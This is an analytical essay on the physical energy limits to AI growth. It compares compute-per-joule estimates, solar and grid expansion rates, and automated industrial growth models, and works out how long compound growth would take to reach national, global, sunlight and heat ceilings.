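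Forethought's estimate that AI's power use could grow by five orders of magnitude is fair if solar panels cover all the land or most of the planet, because its errors partly cancel. If people set aside 1% of the land for panels, power use could grow by only about two orders of magnitude. Most of the growth Forethought estimated therefore depends on how much of the Earth people are willing to cover.

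Forethought calls its estimate of 23 orders of magnitude in total a rough research note. It says the estimate ignores human constraints and that regulation or diminishing returns could stop progress long before these limits, so quoting the total as a forecast is misleading.

### Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Sharma estimates how much AI computation each level of energy use could support by multiplying power, the share of it given to computing, and FLOP per joule. He then divides the result by 10^16 FLOP/s, a rough estimate of the human brain's processing rate, to get the number of "brain-equivalents". Published estimates of that rate range from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on which events in the brain count as operations, so the brain-equivalent figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

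At 10^12 FLOP per joule, all of today's primary energy would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brain-equivalents. Sharma estimates that the world's AI hardware performed between 2 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP/s in 2024, thousands of times less. Sharma concludes that "physical capacity is not what binds" and that what matters is how people divide the energy and who has access to AI.

This follows only if people want much less AI than the ceiling allows. Sharma's benchmark is one brain-equivalent per person, which for ten billion people takes 10^26 FLOP/s, five times what today's energy supply would support at present efficiency. Sharma writes that the present supply already exceeds this level, but according to the paper's table, that supply would support only a fifth of the computation needed.

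| FLOP per joule | Power for one brain-equivalent per person | Share of today's primary energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (now, sustained) | 100 TW | 500% |
| 10^13 | 10 TW | 50% |
| 10^14 | 1 TW | 5% |
| 5 × 10^15 (chip limit) | 20 GW | 0.1% |

At the chip limit, AI for everyone would need only slightly more power than AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Physical capacity would therefore hardly be a constraint at that limit, although it is a serious one at today's efficiency. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma accepts that energy remains the constraint if efficiency stops improving.

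Growth in demand makes the conclusion harder to defend. Sharma estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If that continued, a single run in 2035 would take about 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP. At present efficiency, it would use 7,000 TWh, a quarter of the electricity the world consumed in 2025. If computation grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, as other researchers have estimated, the run would use more electricity than the whole world consumed in 2025. At a factor of ten a year, it would use as much energy as humanity would use in 500 years at today's rate.

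Sharma therefore also concludes that training runs will outgrow any reasonable energy budget by the mid-2030s unless chips become much more efficient. Both conclusions come from the same formula, but the first compares the ceiling with a fixed amount of AI and the second with an amount that keeps growing. If all AI computation grew from its 2024 level as fast as the largest training runs, it would use all of today's energy supply in six to seven and a half years. Improving efficiency to 10^14 FLOP per joule would cut the energy used by the 2035 run from 7,000 TWh to 70 TWh, about as much as data centers added to their annual use in 2025.

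### Re-running evolution

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, by adding up the computation that animals' nervous systems did over roughly a billion years. The figure serves as a rough upper bound on the computation AI would need, because if nothing better works, people could in principle find intelligence the way evolution did.

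| Power supply | Time at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Time at 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity | 960 million years | 190,000 years |
| World primary energy | 160 million years | 32,000 years |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 2.6 million years | 520 years |
| Panels with 30% efficiency over all land and sea | 110,000 years | 23 years |
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 18,000 years | under 4 years |

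With the world's present electricity use and today's chips, the calculation would take about as long as evolution itself did.

This kind of calculation can rule out a specific plan, such as repeating evolution with chips like today's. Even if Cotra's figure is a hundred times too high, that would still take 180 years of all the sunlight striking the Earth. The times in the first column are not forecasts, though, because chips are improving. A project that waited 21 years for chips 207 times as efficient would need about 90 years of that sunlight instead of 18,000.

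The calculation cannot rule out AI of any particular ability, because engineers do not have to copy evolution's blind search. Epoch AI's central assumption for an AI that can do all human work, also taken from Cotra's report, is 30,000 times lower. Better software could reduce the requirement further, to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP with the full factor of 10,000 that GATE allows. Today's data centers could perform that in two weeks with chips at the limit.

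The estimate of under four years assumes that solar panels turn every photon into electricity and that all the arithmetic uses 4-bit numbers, so it does not show that the project is feasible. The chip limit is uncertain, and moving it two standard deviations either way would change the time to two months or 90 years. The computers would also have to perform almost 10^33 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of about two million R200 chips for every person alive.

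Chip manufacturing also limits computation. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that manufacturing will allow more than 10^36 FLOP in total by 2034. That is a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's figure, but it would still take more energy than the world could spare. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, it would use as much energy as humanity now uses in 160 years. At the chip limit, it would take 6 TW for a year, almost twice the world's electricity use.

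## Which ceiling matters on which timescale

The sunlight striking the Earth carries about three million times as much power as data centers use now, but steady compound growth covers even that factor in a limited time. If power use grows by the same percentage every year, the time it takes to reach a ceiling is:

**years = ln(ceiling ÷ present power) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)**

Data centers drew an average of 55 GW in 2025, and the world's electricity use averages 3.3 TW, or 60 times as much. At 15% growth a year, data centers would need about 29 years to use as much electricity as the whole world uses now. This is ln(60)/ln(1.15) = 4.09/0.140, where ln is the natural logarithm.

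The 15% rate is close to the 17% growth in data centers' power use in 2025 and to the roughly 14% a year that the IEA's projection for 2030 requires. The last column of the table starts from the 17 GW that AI-focused sites drew in 2025 and applies their 50% growth rate from that year.

| Ceiling, fixed at today's level | All data centers, 15% a year | All data centers, doubling every year | AI-focused sites, 50% a year |
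|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity (506 GW) | 16 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| China's electricity (1,184 GW) | 22 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| World electricity (3.3 TW) | 29 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| World primary energy (20 TW) | 42 years | 8.5 years | 17 years |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1,220 TW) | 72 years | 14 years | 28 years |
| All sunlight striking the Earth (173,000 TW) | 107 years | 22 years | 40 years |

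These times are simple arithmetic and should not be read as forecasts, because they do not account for who would build the power stations, how much power everyone else would use, or whether anyone would pay for that much computing.

The height of a ceiling has little effect on when growth reaches it. Doubling a ceiling adds five years at 15% growth and one year if power use doubles every year. The starting point also matters little. Carbon Brief reports that the Energy Institute puts data centers' electricity use at 788 TWh, an average of 90 GW and 62% more than the IEA's figure. That gap is much larger than the one between the IEA and Gartner, but starting from 90 GW would shorten the times in the 15% column by only three and a half years. The growth rate matters far more. Data centers would take 107 years to reach total sunlight at 15% annual growth and 157 years at 10%.

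Some of the ceilings also rise over time. If world electricity use grows 3.6% a year, the rate the IEA forecasts to 2030, data centers growing 15% a year would take 39 years to catch up with it, not 29. World electricity use would then be about 13 TW.

### Five limits to growth in energy use

In April 2026 Nachtrieb and Smith used a similar formula to argue that AI brings the physical limits on energy use much closer. Nachtrieb is at MIT's business school, and Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if data centers moved into space. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's growth continues.

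They write the time to reach a limit as t = k ÷ r, where r is the growth rate and k depends on how far away the limit is. For most of their limits, k is the logarithm of the limit divided by present energy use. Growth compounds continuously, so r = 0.15 means 16.2% a year. They start from humanity's total energy use, which they put at 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW.

| Limit | Years at r = 0.03 | Years at r = 0.15 |
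|---|---|---|
| People use up all fuel on Earth, including the deuterium in seawater | 680 | 150 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C | 330 | 67 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight striking the Earth | 300 | 60 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 200 |
| Expansion to new stars would have to exceed the speed of light | 1,340 | 240 |

The fuel limit is reached when cumulative consumption equals the stock. At r = 0.15, a thousand times more deuterium would delay this by only 46 years.

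The speed-of-light limit assumes that people collect the output of every star inside a growing sphere. If the sphere's volume grows at a rate r, its radius grows at a third of that rate, so its edge reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3 ÷ r light-years. At r = 0.15 per year, that radius is 20 light-years, and the stars within it emit about 130 times the Sun's output. Nachtrieb and Smith describe this stage as the move to a Type III civilization, which uses the output of a galaxy. By their own formula, growth at that rate would have to end long before people could use that much power.

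The estimate for sunlight is too short because it applies the growth rate of data centers to all energy use. Data centers account for about 0.3% of the world's primary energy. Cars, steelworks and boilers use most of the rest, and there is no sign that their energy use will grow 15% a year. If data centers alone grow at r = 0.15, starting from 55 GW, their power use will equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 100 years instead of 60. Other energy use, growing at 2% a year, would be about 150 TW by then, too little to change the result.

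Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI's electricity use will equal the rest of the world's by about 2050. From a starting point of 415 TWh in 2024, this date holds only if the rest of the world's use stops growing. If that use keeps growing at the 2.9% a year they report for electricity, the two become equal in about 2059.

Their heat limit has a different problem. Their equations start from a planet at 255 K (−18°C), the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect, and warm it to the boiling point of water. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 K halves the heat needed, from about 440,000 to 220,000 TW, but shortens the time to reach the limit at r = 0.15 by only five years. On their assumptions, it would take 27 years to reach a much lower limit, such as the 1,220 TW that would warm the planet by a degree or two.

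The fuel limit could never take effect on Earth. In the last year before the deuterium ran out, energy use at r = 0.15 would be over 400,000 times the sunlight striking the Earth. To radiate that much heat, the planet would have to reach about 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

Nachtrieb and Smith support their formulas with a simulation in which AI's energy use grows at 0.15 a year and all other use at 0.02. Rising demand leads to orders for mines, reactors and solar panels, which become capacity after a delay and later wear out. Solar panels cover the Earth's land in about 2100, and fusion supplies the growth until the deuterium is gone in about 2200. The simulation therefore leaves out heat, since otherwise it would have to stop by about 2130, when AI's energy use would heat the planet to the boiling point.

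The 2100 date for solar panels is consistent with the growth rates, since AI would use about 4,200 TW by then, close to the 5,500 TW that panels with 20% efficiency would produce if they covered all the world's land. But the simulation cannot show whether AI's growth would last that long, because the growth rates are fixed inputs. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written training text, possibly by 2032.

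### How fast supply grows

Growth of 15% a year gets harder to supply as the total gets larger. Data centers that draw 55 GW need about 8 GW more the next year, while data centers that drew 3.3 TW would need about 500 GW more. That is more than five times the increase in the world's average electricity use in 2025, which was about 91 GW.

Solar power is growing fastest. The world added 605 GW of panels in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and solar generation rose by about 600 TWh. The IEA calls this the largest increase by any source in one year, apart from recoveries after crises. The increase averages 68 GW over the year, more than all data centers use. It is also more than eight times the growth in data center use, which was 70 TWh.

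If data centers' electricity use kept growing 15% a year, in about 15 years they would draw about 460 GW, and their use would be rising by as much each year as solar generation rose in 2025. Until then, adding solar power at the 2025 rate would be enough to cover data centers' growth worldwide, though other users want that power too. Solar supplied about 70% of the growth in total electricity generation in 2025.

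Location and timing make the comparison less favorable for AI. According to the IEA, about 55% of the new solar generation was in China. The United States accounts for 45% of data centers' electricity use. Solar panels also generate nothing at night. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) estimates that the world installed 250 GWh of batteries in 2025, enough to move 14% of the new solar generation from midday to other hours. That is about 90 TWh a year. A site running around the clock on solar power must store about two-thirds of its electricity, so these batteries could support about 130 TWh of steady supply, nearly twice the growth in data centers' use. Battery prices fell 45% in 2025.

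Forecasters disagree about whether solar growth will keep accelerating. Ember finds that solar generation has been doubling about every three years and grew more than tenfold, from 256 TWh in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects it to rise by a little over 600 TWh a year until 2030, about the same as in 2025. Generation would then reach about 5,800 TWh in 2030, compared with about 8,800 TWh if it kept doubling every three years. The difference is equivalent to an average of 340 GW, three times what the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030.

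Whole power systems grow much more slowly than solar power because old plants make up a large part of the total and many are retiring.

| Electricity system | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| World use, 2014–2024 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| World use, IEA forecast for 2026–2030 | 3.6% | 20 years |
| China's use, past decade | 6.5% | 11 years |
| China's use, IEA forecast to 2030 | 4.9% | 14 years |
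| US use, IEA forecast to 2030 | nearly 2% | 35 years |
| World solar generation, 2022–2025 | 28% | 3 years |

If world electricity use grew as fast as China's has, it would reach 20 TW in about 29 years and 1,220 TW in about 94. If solar generation kept doubling every three years, it would reach 20 TW in 2043 and 1,220 TW in about 2061. No energy source has kept growing that fast once it supplied a large share of the world's energy. The IEA projects slower solar growth. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), the agency expects solar panels to pass coal plants by 2035, while solar at its recent pace would do so around 2031.

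Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). If the new plants average 15% to 25% of their capacity, they will generate 1.8 to 3 TW, though some of that will replace old coal plants. Even under the IEA's conventional outlook, then, the new plants would generate more than half as much electricity as all of today's plants do.

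### Panels that repay their energy

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as people used to make it. For a large solar farm with today's silicon panels, this is about a year. The payback time limits how fast solar power could grow using only its own output:

**highest growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time**

With an energy payback time of one year, solar power could grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, doubling every eight months, if it used all its output to build more panels. At its current continuous growth rate of 25% a year, it uses about a quarter of its output this way.

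Dupont and colleagues use less favorable accounting and get a longer payback time. They estimate that panels in Seville return about eight times the energy spent on them over 25 years, so they take about three years to repay it. If solar power had to supply all the energy for its own growth, it could double at most every 2.2 years on these figures, and its recent doubling time of three years would be close to the limit. But it doesn't have to, because factories also use coal, gas and hydropower.

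Energy payback sets only an upper limit on how fast solar power can grow. Panels also need factories, mines, workers, power lines and buyers, and a shortage of any of these would slow construction. Higher ceilings would matter for AI within a few decades only if people or machines could expand all of these together.

### Factories that build more factories

Some researchers think AI could do this by running robots that build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-run factories could make the parts for more factories. Finally, very small machines could copy themselves much faster, as small organisms do.

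Forethought estimates in two ways how fast the number of robots could double with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies. The first estimate starts from American manufacturing in 2022, when manufacturers' physical capital was worth about twice the value they added that year. If they had spent all that added value on more factories, their capital would have doubled in about two years. Forethought expects skilled AI management to shorten this to a year or less.

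The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, do twice as much in each, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year and would repay its cost in five months. Building new factories that quickly would cost more, which lengthens the payback time to one or two years, and cheap AI planning shortens it to about one. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

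Forethought describes its work as a rough research note and says it has low confidence in the estimates. Both methods use today's prices for robots and factories, but mass construction would raise the prices of machinery, steel and skilled labor. Only the second method allows for this.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, counting the whole supply chain. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Together they make it possible to calculate how long an industry's equipment would take to produce its own replacement, including the steel, power and machinery that suppliers would need. Binder assumes that robots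 and chips replace all human labor and that production methods otherwise stay the same. The economy then doubles about once a year if it reinvests all its output, or every 20 months if it reinvests half.

The economy could not grow at that rate immediately because it makes too few machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, from the research series behind Binder's essay, models the transition industry by industry, with living standards held at today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because today's output is small compared with what the growing economy needs. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment.

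With factories running around the clock, utilities double in 2.4 years if new plants start operating as soon as they are paid for. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two. If people reinvest only 30% of output and new plants take a year to build, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

The size of the initial investment has a small effect, for the same reason that a ceiling's height has a small effect on crossing times. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if 13% of GDP is spent on the automated sector, and in about twelve years if 0.1% is.

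If world electricity use followed this path, doubling in four years and then every two, it would reach 20 TW about seven years after full automation and 1,220 TW after about 19. Solar panels would cover all the world's land after about 23 years. Binder's figures describe the United States, so applying them to the world assumes that other countries could automate equally quickly. The figures also assume that the growing economy can keep burning fossil fuels. If it used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead, Binder expects the economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

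### How likely is very fast growth?

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder's model begins after AI and robots can already do all the work in the economy. They cannot do this today. Binder writes that current systems are not close and that his attempts to automate his own job failed.

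History is another reason for doubt. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and economic growth, the more skeptical debater accepts that growth has sometimes accelerated and occasionally passed 10% a year. But he points out that people do not usually credit those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that several transformative technologies have arrived since the First Industrial Revolution without explosive growth. Binder would answer that none of those technologies replaced workers altogether. Building more factories soon stopped being worthwhile because each one needed people to run it.

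Robots may also fail at some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That could raise world electricity use from 3.3 TW to 66 TW, which is more than today's primary energy use but far below the 1,220 TW heat benchmark. A small remaining need for human work could therefore greatly delay reaching the sunlight and heat ceilings.

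The input-output model also groups the economy into 71 industries, which could hide a shortage inside one of them. For example, a few companies make the machines that produce the most advanced chips, but the model treats their output like any other manufacturing. Most of the extra power would be of little use to AI without enough chips.

Governments and the public might also refuse to cover much of the world's land with solar panels, which would displace farms, forests and towns. Binder thinks a ban would fail because production would move to whichever state or country allowed it, and the others would then fall behind economically and militarily. That argument is strong for factories, which need little land, but weaker for covering whole regions with panels, since the people who live there would have a say.

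### The next few years: connections and sites

Until about 2030, the ceiling that matters is how much power new data centers can get where companies want to build them. The world generates far more electricity than these data centers need, but connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building the data center. Asianet Newsable reports that in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, the combined power demand of planned data centers far exceeds the peak demand the grids can support.

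Spending on grids has not kept up. The IEA says annual grid investment needs to rise by about half by 2030, from $400 billion. Data center investment was $565 billion in 2025.

Faster grid connections would raise this ceiling, for example through agreements that let grid operators limit a site's power at busy times. Companies can also generate electricity on site with gas or solar. If chips or memory are scarcer than power, as they may be until at least the end of 2027, the number of chips that factories can make will matter more than the power ceiling.

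### About a decade: national generation

Once companies can connect sites more quickly, a country's total generation becomes the constraint. This will probably happen in the United States in the 2030s. American data centers drew about 25 GW on average in 2025, if they still accounted for 45% of data center power use worldwide. If their use grows 15% a year, it would reach 23% of today's US generation in about 11 years, matching data centers' share in Ireland. If US generation also grows 2% a year, reaching that share would take about 13 years.

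Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA, which expects the same share through 2030. For data centers to grow much faster than the IEA expects, the whole grid would have to expand faster, or they would have to take electricity that other customers now use.

AI would reach this ceiling sooner if it grew faster. If US AI-focused sites had 45% of the world's AI power in 2025 and kept growing 50% a year, they would reach 23% of US generation by about 2032. Companies could delay this by building in other countries. China will probably reach its national ceiling later than the United States because its grid is larger and growing faster, and it has fewer data centers.

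### Several decades: world totals

World electricity use becomes a useful ceiling from about 2040. Data centers growing at 15% a year would use a tenth of the world's electricity in 13 years if the total stayed at today's level, or in 17 years if it grew 3.6% a year. A tenth would be enough to raise prices and cause political trouble in many countries. Using all of it would take decades more.

World primary energy is less likely to matter in practice, because AI running on new solar farms would not take fuel away from anyone. It is mainly useful as a size comparison. For AI to use 20 TW before 2040, world electricity use would have to grow sixfold in about 14 years, or 14% a year, and all of it would have to go to AI. Electricity use in China, which has the fastest-growing large grid, grew by an average of 6.5% a year over the past decade.

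These ceilings could matter much sooner, or stop mattering, if automated factories built power plants quickly. They would matter later if data center growth slowed, as the IEA expects, or if more efficient chips let companies do more AI work without using more power. But more efficient chips might also increase demand by making AI cheaper, so they could either raise or lower power use.

### After sustained fast growth: sunlight and heat

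Sunlight and waste heat will limit AI only if power use keeps growing rapidly long after data centers have become the world's largest users of electricity. At 15% annual growth, data centers' power use would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 72 years. No country's electricity system has grown that fast for nearly that long.

The power source changes the date by only about a decade. Fusion plants add about 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, so data centers running on fusion would release 1,220 TW of heat when they used about 490 TW of electricity, after 65 years. Solar panels over grassland add half a unit, so data centers running on them would reach the same heat when they used 2,440 TW, after 77 years.

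Land would probably become a constraint well before total sunlight did. Solar farms on 1% of the world's land could supply about 9 TW with today's technology and spacing. If solar generation kept doubling every three years, it would reach 9 TW in about 2040. People would then have to decide how much more land to give to solar farms, even though Earth would still receive thousands of times more sunlight than they were using.

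Full automation of physical work would change this timetable most. By Binder's figures, the heat benchmark would be about 20 years away once machines could do all the work, rather than most of a century away. The dates then depend mainly on when AI and robots reach that point, which energy calculations can't determine. Moving computers into orbit would delay reaching the ceilings on land and heat, if launches became cheap and frequent enough.
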